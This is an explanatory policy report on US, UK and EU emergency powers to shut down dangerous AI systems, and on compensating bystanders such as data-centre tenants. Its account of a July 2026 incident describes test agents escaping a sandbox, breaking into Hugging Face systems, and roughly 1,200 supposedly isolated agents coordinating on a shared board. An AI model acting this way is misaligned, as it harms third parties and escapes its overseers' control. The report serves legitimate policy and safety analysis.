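# Emergency Legal Powers for Dangerous AI Incidents, and Compensation for Bystanders

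## What counts as an AI emergency, and who can be harmed by the response?

An AI emergency is a situation in which an artificial intelligence system causes or threatens serious harm so quickly that a government may have to act within hours. Officials might order a company to switch off a system, make a data centre cut its power, or disconnect part of a network. Such steps usually require notice, a hearing or a court order, but an emergency power lets officials act faster or with fewer prior checks. Before using the power, they must make a specific finding, which lawyers call the trigger, for example that a system is running outside its developer's control.

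Emergency measures can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger. If a government cuts the power to a data centre to stop a dangerous AI system, a shop whose website is hosted there goes offline too. This raises the questions of what a government may do in an emergency and who compensates the shop.

### How a large model runs

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The weights are a file, and they do nothing until a computer loads them and does arithmetic on them together with the user's text, a step called inference. Large models need many specialised chips for inference, so most of it happens in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own heavy power supply and cooling. Many companies that use a data centre own nothing in it and rent computing capacity from an operator. The programs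 of several of these cloud tenants may run side by side on one machine. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can run commands or open websites over many steps without a person approving each one.

A developer that runs its model on computers it controls can stop inference there, which cuts off all the customers who use its service at once. This does not stop copies running elsewhere. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy without contacting the developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains a harmless example. The company, whose platform developers use to store and share AI models, ran the model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, which it could do because the model's weights are public. Its copy would have kept working even if the developer of GLM-5.2 had closed its own service that day.

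To stop a copy like that, somebody has to find the machines and then get their owner to act. In an intermediate case, such as the best-documented real incident, the model stays with its developer but its agents leave programs on other people's computers. Stopping inference then cuts off new instructions, but the victims still have to deal with the leftover programs and stolen passwords.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

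In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated environments with no open route to the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in an internal service and reached the public internet. They looked for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems Hugging Face uses to serve its users, and in under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

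The count of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are estimates because METR had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, for much of the reading, and its data was missing a small part of the activity.

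Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its monitoring flagged odd activity, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 16 July it told the public that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the two events. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI 2026). This may give Hugging Face slightly too much credit, because METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. The agents were still working their way through OpenAI's own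 network up to 19 July.

OpenAI began stopping the tests after investigating the alert. By 23 July its staff reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the model itself. It also quarantined the model's weights, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which the first sweep had missed even though OpenAI was searching its own computers and had every reason to hurry.

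A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline, and it resumed testing two days later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This complicates the design of an emergency power, because the developer's staff are the first to see the evidence for a trigger, and in this case they did not recognise its significance.

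Two private companies contained the incident. As far as the record shows, public authorities played a small part. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies. According to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended ten days earlier. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies, but no public authority.

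The public debate since then has been mostly about blame. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found lawyers and former officials divided over whether the main US anti-hacking statute applies when no human told the agents to attack anyone. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit would not bring such a charge under the present law. Another lawyer thought that after several such incidents a company could no longer claim ignorance. Either way, a prosecution comes months after the incident and does not shut down the agents.

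### When does an incident become a loss of control?

Most writers on AI emergencies use the term "loss of control". It means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or operator and that regaining control is costly or impossible, but the details vary widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus. They worry that a vague term will lead people to raise false alarms over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones.

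RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first studies of emergency response to AI loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Its summary gives no scale of severity and reports that nobody has set clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response. Its recommendations to governments mostly concern preparation before an emergency. They should agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detection, track computing resources, open channels for whistleblowers and consider mandatory incident reports. Developers should prepare fast and flexible containment.

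Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from a narrower definition, taken from the *International AI Safety Report*, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, an emergency plan is no use, and a government can only act beforehand to make that outcome less likely. Where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, Gruetzemacher separates adversarial incidents, where the system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, where, for instance, many systems interact faster than humans can follow. The responses fall into three classes.

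| Class | What the severity of the incident justifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to the disruption of a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating one system, automatic kill switches |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting network links |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Switching off power supply and production |

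Gruetzemacher gives an order of steps for the response but no timetable. The first is containment, which means cutting the system off from the computers, networks and power it depends on. For accidental incidents, this should happen through circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed beforehand, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. At national level, that requires networks that engineers can split into sections, controls on who gets computing power, and a regulator with authority to order emergency shutdowns. Against an adversarial system, officials should escalate step by step, with higher authorisation for each step, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they lift the measures too early, a dormant copy of the system may start up again.

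Verification is the framework's weak point. A Class 2 shutdown calls for extremely high confidence that the danger is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that reaching it may take time. The framework is also based more on imagined scenarios than on experience, and Gruetzemacher calls the lines between the classes grey.

Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. It fits the first half of RAND's definition, because human oversight failed to constrain the agents. It probably was not a loss of control under the definition Gruetzemacher uses, because OpenAI could end the agents' runs on its own machines. "Deviation", the lowest grade used by Stix and colleagues, seems the best fit. It covers events that do some harm but stay below the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level events. A law that used the strictest definition as its trigger would have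 given officials no power in July, while one that used the loosest might give them power over many ordinary software failures.

### What a government could do, and whom it would hurt

The possible interventions run roughly from mild to drastic.

1. Slow or restrict a model. The developer limits how much work the model does, takes away tools such as internet access, or admits fewer users. Paying customers suffer, and some of them may be fighting the emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' ordinary safety filters blocked its requests, because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It turned to GLM-5.2 for that reason.
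2. Shut down a hosted model. Every customer loses the service, including companies that have built their own products on it, and then those companies' customers lose theirs.
3. Order a cloud or data-centre operator to cut power. This can stop a copy that the developer does not control. It also stops the other tenants of the building, and it costs the operator income even if the operator did nothing wrong.
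4. Disconnect networks. Everyone who relies on the connection is a potential victim: shops that take card payments, people who work from home, patients whose doctors monitor them remotely.
5. Clean or disable third-party machines. Officials, or a company acting for them, remove the system from the computers of people who may not know it is there. The owners risk lost files and broken devices, and a factory may stand still if the machine was running its production line.
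6. Destroy equipment. The owner loses the hardware for good, and tenants lose any data they had stored only there.

The order is only approximate. Removing a program from a home router might do its owner no harm, while a two-day network outage could hurt a whole region. Gruetzemacher's Class 2 goes beyond the list and would probably affect billions of people through medical care, food and water.

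The harm to outsiders also depends on how precisely officials can target the machines a dangerous system is using. Gruetzemacher does not assume they will know which machines those are, and thinks indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, even likely. He also argues that decision-makers will authorise a shutdown more readily if they know the damage will be manageable. He is thinking of food, medicine and electricity, but compensating the people who bear the damage could plausibly have the same effect.

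### Powers, bystanders and losses

A legislature can settle these matters beforehand. Pre-specified authority is an emergency power whose trigger, holder, permitted measures and review lawmakers have written into law before the emergency. Two members of Congress tried to create such a power when they proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Improvised action is a response that relies on laws made for other purposes, or on a claim of necessity, because nobody wrote a law for the case. As of 9 September, Congress had not passed a law defining an AI incident or assigning responsibility for investigating one (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

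A bystander is a person or business that neither caused the incident nor was responsible for the system, but is harmed by the incident or the response. A response loss is the part of a bystander's loss caused by the government's intervention rather than by the AI system. Hugging Face was a bystander in July, but it had no response loss because its costs came from the agents and its own clean-up. A bystander can also suffer both kinds of loss. If a system has already corrupted half of a company's files when officials cut the power, the company may have trouble proving how much of its loss came from each.

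The data-centre case is a hypothetical example with invented figures. An AI system has escaped from its developer and is running on machines in a large data centre, which also houses the computer systems of 1,000 small businesses and one hospital. The operator cannot quickly tell which machines the escaped system is using, so the government orders the operator to cut power to the whole building for 48 hours. Each business loses $15,000, or $15 million in all, and the hospital loses $5 million, for a total of $20 million.

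The escaped system never touched the tenants' own files or programs, so the entire $20 million is response loss. The order would still fit in Class 0, the mildest class on Gruetzemacher's scale, because it disrupts a single data centre. The sum excludes the operator's own lost income and any harm to patients.

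## Which emergency powers does the US government already have?

Congress has given the president many emergency powers, nearly all of them before large AI models existed. A president who wanted to stop an escaped AI system would have to rely on a law about sanctions, defence contracts or telephone lines. In the data-centre case, the operator might agree to cut the power, but it would probably want a lawful order first, because it has promised its tenants continuous service and they could sue. An unwilling operator would ask a court to block the order.

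| Power | Who holds it | How it ends | Payment written into the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | President | After a year unless the president renews it, or by a joint resolution of Congress | None |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President, usually through the Treasury | With the national emergency behind it | None |
| Defense Production Act | President, who delegates to departments | The main powers lapse unless Congress keeps extending them | The price of what the government buys |
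| Communications Act, section 706 | President, who has delegated it to his science office | For cables, at most six months after the war or threat of war | Compensation to owners for "use or control" |
| Homeland Security emergency directives | Secretary of Homeland Security | When the secretary withdraws the directive | None |
| Stafford Act | President, through the disaster agency FEMA | When the president closes the declaration | Disaster aid, but not for lost business income |
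| State emergency statutes | Governor | Often within weeks, unless the legislature agrees to more | Varies by state |

### National emergencies and sanctions

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency by proclamation, and the act does not define what counts as one. The declaration makes emergency powers in other statutes available, and the president must name the ones he will use. The declaration alone does not allow him to give orders to a company. *Senate Report 93-549*, which preceded the act, counted 470 emergency provisions, including powers to seize property and control communications.

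National emergencies tend to last a long time. In September 2024, President Biden renewed the emergency that President George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (the notice is printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*). Congress can end an emergency early, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

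The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main law behind American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. He may then block or prohibit the use of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These powers can apply to computing. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

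In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the latest ruling on the act's scope, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to put tariffs on them. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear words from Congress before they accept that it delegated a power of great economic importance. Those three rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes. The other three in the majority thought that an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so no majority rejected the exception. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and it treated blocking goods and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of the act.

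IEEPA would therefore fit well if foreign hackers had stolen the model and were running it in the data centre. A ban on the use of their property is the kind of order presidents have issued under the act for decades. The case for using it is much weaker if the system escaped from an American developer into an American building. One of the 1,000 tenants might be foreign-owned, and its equipment could then meet the property requirement, but that would not make the threat foreign.

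The act also has an exception for informational materials, which stops the president from using the act to block books, films and similar works from crossing the border. In June 2026, a plaintiff argued that this exception covers an AI model and its answers. The argument was a response to a Commerce Department order that used export-control law to make the AI developer Anthropic withhold two models from foreign nationals. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, IEEPA would be an even weaker basis for that order than export-control law, partly because of the exception. The exception is less of an obstacle to cutting a data center's power, because a power cut targets the machines rather than what a model tells its users.

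### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get military supplies first. Under its priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other orders. Under its allocation power, he can decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. The president has to find that the step promotes the national defence, but the Act defines "national defence" broadly. The definition, as quoted in the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". That could plausibly cover the response to an AI system that threatens hospitals or the power grid.

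Supporters of a broad reading see the act as a general tool for AI policy. The Center for American Progress lists it among the powers the White House could already use on AI, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that a president could use it to obtain chips for a public cloud. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests saving the allocation power for an emergency. In the data-centre case, a government lawyer could build on these arguments by saying that computing capacity is a service, the building is a facility, and the president would be allocating both away from their present users for 48 hours.

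That argument stretches the act a long way. Both powers exist to direct goods and services towards the nation's defence needs, but a shutdown would not direct computing capacity to anyone. Courts may not even let officials demand products that a company does not already make. According to Lawfare, the disaster and homeland security agencies believe they can demand such products, but the act does not clearly authorise this, and the major questions doctrine counts against them. A court that doubted this power would probably be at least as doubtful about using the act to order a shutdown.

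Past practice does not help much either, because neither President Biden nor President Trump used the Defense Production Act to shut anything down. Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to make developers report on their largest training runs. In June 2026, Trump invoked it so that arms manufacturers could make voluntary agreements about munitions (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief, examines how a president could lawfully apply the act to AI.

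An operator might want an order under the act, because nobody who complies with one is liable for damages that result from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* calls this protection a critical part of the system. In the data-centre case, it would prevent the operator's tenants from recovering their $20 million loss by suing the operator for breach of contract.

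The act's main powers may also have lapsed when an incident happens, because they have an expiry date, which Congress keeps moving. The liability protection is one of the few provisions that do not expire. In December 2025 Congress moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft of the next stopgap law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changed this to 11 December, and the president signed the stopgap on 2 September. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that congressional leaders were still negotiating on 3 December over what would follow. Congress does not seem to want to abandon the act, since a House committee approved a modernised version by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, according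 to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

### Section 706 and the closing of networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a federal shutdown power. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the president may close radio stations and remove their equipment after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. He may close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

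Popular accounts tend to blur this difference. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the whole section as available in wartime or a national emergency, which is correct for radio, but a national emergency alone is not enough for wires. An AI emergency in peacetime might let the president close mobile-phone masts, which are radio stations, but it would not let him close the fibre-optic cables that connect a data centre to the internet.

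However, the United States was still at war with Iran in late November 2026, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The section does not require a declaration of war by Congress or any connection between the closed facility and the enemy. The president must only judge the closure necessary for national security and defence. He could proclaim a state of war with Iran and, on the same day, order a data centre's network links closed because of an AI system.

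A court might well reject this use of one emergency to deal with another. The war is itself in dispute. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that Democrats in Congress were trying to bar money for offensive operations that Congress has not authorised. The wording is also a problem, because a "facility for wire communication" naturally means cables and switches, and it is a stretch to include computers that run a model. If the order covered only the cables, the escaped system would be cut off but would keep running, and the tenants' websites would go offline as they would in a power cut.

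The fines are very small by modern standards. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In the data-centre case, each small business loses three times that. Prison is a more serious threat, since an individual who wilfully disobeys can be imprisoned for up to a year.

Section 706 is the only federal law in the table with its own compensation procedure. The president decides what is fair and certifies the sum to Congress, which has to provide the money. An owner who rejects an offer of $1 million receives $750,000 and can sue for the rest. But the procedure applies when the government uses or controls a facility. The section lists closing a facility as a separate measure and attaches no payment to it. Payment goes to the facility's owners, so tenants and their customers would get nothing under this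 procedure even if officials took over the building and ran it.

The president has delegated these powers to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, though only the president can issue the proclamation. Michael Kratsios held that post in July 2026, when officials briefed him on the OpenAI agents. *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, from the disaster relief agency FEMA, describes the section in modest terms, as a basis for delivering public warnings.

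### Cyber directives and disaster relief

The Department of Homeland Security can order emergency action very quickly, but only on the government's own computers. Under federal information-security law, its secretary can issue an emergency directive when a threat endangers an agency's systems. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in network software from SolarWinds, the department ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately. This power does not cover the military or the intelligence agencies.

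A directive can also apply to systems that a contractor runs for an agency. If a federal agency rented space in the data centre, the department could order the agency to disconnect its systems there, and the contractor would have to cooperate. This would protect the agency but give the department no authority over the other tenants' machines or the machines the escaped system is using.

The Stafford Act is the main federal law on disaster relief. Normally a governor asks for help and the president declares an emergency or a major disaster, but the president can act without a request where the main responsibility is federal. The definition of an emergency is broad enough to cover an AI incident, because it depends on whether the president thinks federal help is needed to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. The declaration releases money, staff and equipment, but it does not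 put private companies under federal command.

One provision in the act's part on emergency preparedness might go further, because it allows FEMA's head to acquire facilities by condemnation (compulsory purchase) and take possession immediately. The government could then switch the building off as its new owner, but it would have to pay to buy, or at least lease, an expensive building for a two-day shutdown. A court might also conclude that Congress never meant the provision for shutting down a working business, since it sits among rules on storing and distributing emergency supplies.

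### Governors

State law probably gives the firmest basis for the order. The Cato Institute points out that many state emergency statutes cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, these statutes often let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a dangerous AI system.

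In California, for example, where several of the largest AI developers are based, the Emergency Services Act names cyberterrorism as a possible cause of an emergency. The governor may commandeer private property, but the state must then pay its reasonable value. The governor may also use all of the state's police power, the general authority to protect health and safety, in the affected area. In 2020, governors across the country used similar powers to close businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. A governor could therefore order the operator to cut the power without commandeering anything, and the state might not have to pay.

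After the pandemic, several states cut back these powers. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. These limits would not affect a 48-hour order. The Cato Institute wants legislatures to go further and prohibit commandeering in AI emergencies, because it fears that governors will use sweeping powers on weak evidence.

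A governor's order has a practical weakness because it applies only within the state, and a copy of a model can move to another state in minutes or hours, depending on its size and the connection. The governor would also need to know that the system is in the building, and the developer or a federal agency is more likely to have that information.

### A president without a statute

If no statute fits, the president might claim that the Constitution itself allows him to act. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. He relied on his constitutional powers, not a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

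Lawyers still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, expressly or by implication. It is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever Congress may lawfully control. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in Jackson's "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on abstract theory.

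An order to cut power to the data centre would fall in this middle zone at best. The president's lawyers would stress that lives were at risk, that there were only hours to act, and that Congress had never addressed escaped AI systems. The operator's lawyers would reply that Congress had addressed closing wire communication facilities, in section 706, and had allowed it only in war or under threat of war. That reply is stronger against an order to cut the network than against an order to cut the power. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and rejected this in 1947. If Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act, a later president who acted alone could face the same objection, though a bill that is still pending is little evidence of what Congress wants.

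Jackson's suspicion of emergency claims is still influential. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA were still in effect.

President Trump's 2026 AI initiatives do not change this analysis. The accord he and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, so he cannot use it to force a signatory to stop a model, and data-centre operators that did not sign have made no commitments under it. The "Super Intelligence Force" can have only those powers that the president holds under a statute or the Constitution and can delegate to it. Executive orders bind federal officials, but an order to a private company needs its own legal basis, so the president would still have to rely on the statutes above.

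### Who could order the power cut?

No federal statute clearly supports the order in the data-centre case described, where both the developer and the building are American. The president would probably do best to combine the Defense Production Act with a claim of constitutional power, but would still have a real chance of losing in court. During a war, section 706 is a better basis for cutting the network links. A governor has the strongest case for cutting off the electricity, if the state's statute is as broad as California's.

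The court's judgment might come too late to affect the shutdown. Truman took over the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2 June. A trial judge can block an order within hours, but may hesitate when officials say that lives are in danger. If the operator obeys, the 48 hours will be over before most courts have looked at the case. None of these laws clearly entitles the tenants to payment for their $20 million in losses. Unless Congress or a state legislature chooses to pay them, the tenants would have to argue that the Constitution requires compensation.

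## Which powers do other governments have?

British and Chinese officials could probably order the power to be cut in the data-centre case under general emergency laws. Australian ministers could do so if the building counts as critical infrastructure. The European Union has a law specifically about AI models, but the law's strongest powers let officials give orders to a model's developer, who may no longer control an escaped copy. As in the United States, the tenants would have no clear right to recover their $20 million under any of these laws.

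### Britain's general emergency law

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows the government to make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in at least one region of the United Kingdom, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property and disruption of communications or health services. The event may happen abroad. An escaped AI system that could attack hospitals or payment networks would easily fit this definition, but one that only used computing power without permission probably would not.

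The monarch usually makes the regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for an order might cause serious damage. Either way, the emergency must have happened or be about to happen, new legal provision must be necessary to deal with it, and the need must be urgent.

Britain's necessity test gives a government leeway when it faces a new kind of danger. New provision counts as necessary if ministers cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether an existing law would be enough. Doubts about whether an older statute covers a shutdown would therefore help the minister, whereas in the United States similar doubts about the Defense Production Act would help the data-centre operator in court.

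The minister must also declare that the regulations contain only appropriate measures, that their effect is proportionate to the emergency and that they are compatible with human rights law. A court can strike down regulations that fail these tests.

Within these limits, emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can ban activities, suspend other laws and let an official give orders on the spot, so they could easily authorise a 48-hour power cut. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. Anyone who disobeys the regulations faces at most three months in prison, or a fine.

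Regulations can also provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation". Whoever makes the regulations therefore decides whether to pay, within limits set by the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. The wording covers only property that officials take or destroy, so the government might pay nothing for the effects of an order to cut the power, as in California.

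Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. A vote, like a court ruling in the United States, would probably come too late to affect a 48-hour shutdown, and rejecting the regulations would not undo what officials had already done.

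British governments have been reluctant to use the Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead. Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's guidance for emergency planners, describes the powers as a last resort and warns planners not to count on them. The UK government is now reviewing the whole Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* asks emergency responders and experts for their views ahead of a report due in 2027.

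Another British statute, the Communications Act 2003, deals more directly with customers' losses. Section 132 lets the government make the regulator Ofcom suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security. Ofcom may then require the provider to compensate its customers. A shop that lost its internet connection might recover something this way, but the money would come from a provider that may be just as innocent as the shop. It would also be hard to argue that the section covers a data centre's electricity.

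### Are the British powers enough?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, argued in a September 2025 report that the government lacks the powers it needs to intervene in an AI crisis and depends too heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. It wants a future AI bill to let the government demand information from these companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the report.

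Emergency regulations could authorise every item on that list, so the claim about missing powers, taken literally, goes too far. The argument is much stronger for the period before an emergency. Ministers cannot make the regulations until an emergency is at least about to happen, and they may need the developer's information to know that it is. The Centre therefore also wants companies to be legally required to report serious incidents, and the leading ones to take part in regular exercises. But a reporting duty only helps once the company has understood what is happening, which OpenAI was slow to do in July 2026.

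### The British "kill switch" amendments

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting important computer systems. He worked with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the amendment.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State a "last-resort" power to shut down a data centre or an AI system. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of an important computer system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a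 reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

One definition might have defeated the clause's purpose by excluding escaped AI systems. The clause covered only AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which meant systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An escaped system running undetected on rented machines may have no users, so the operator's lawyers could have argued that the power did not apply.

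NC12 was better than the 2004 Act at making operators prepare, because the Act's emergency regulations come too late for that. NC12 would have required operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular exercises.

It could also have greatly increased the tenants' losses. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening the data centre. If that process stretched the outage from two days to ten and the losses grew in proportion, the total would rise from $20 million to $100 million.

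The clause would have let the High Court order compensation, but only the operator or provider could have applied for it, not their customers. They could have applied only if officials had used enforcement powers because they believed that somebody had broken the preparation rules or was about to. An operator that had followed every rule and obeyed the shutdown order would have had no claim under the clause, and neither would its tenants.

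ControlAI emphasises that the clause might have produced the first legal definition of superintelligence. The definition would have had little practical effect, because the word was not part of the trigger and appeared only in a list of topics that ministers had to cover in a report every six months.

The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026, as the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs voted on only three amendments that day and rejected all three. NC12 was not among them, and the bill went to the House of Lords the next day.

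In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own version, which would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems and, when national security was under threat, data centres. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He also supported a "red lines" clause, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which would require certain AI services to get approval from the government's AI Security Institute before anyone could offer them in the United Kingdom. Their makers would have to show that the services could not evade shutdown or copy themselves. The clause might prevent some emergencies, but it would not give officials any power during one.

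*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on 14 September that the British government had rejected the calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes the objection that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Virginia, but that is a weak reason to go without a power over data centres in Britain, where a copy of an American model could also run.

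A better reason might be that the government was already seeking wider powers. The bill lets ministers give directions to regulated companies to protect national security. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would extend this to other businesses that provide essential goods or services. They would also let ministers order a company to stop using, remove or disable any supplier's product that could endanger national security. Ministers would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate. They could skip consultation if consulting would harm national security, and they could forbid the company to reveal that the order exists.

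Such a direction could plausibly require an operator to disable the machines that an escaped system is using. The amendments do not require anyone to prepare for a shutdown, and the new clauses on suppliers' products do not provide compensation for customers. The bill was still before a Lords committee in early September. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists sittings on 1 and 3 September.

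### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate such a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do this to check whether the developer is following the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

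Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

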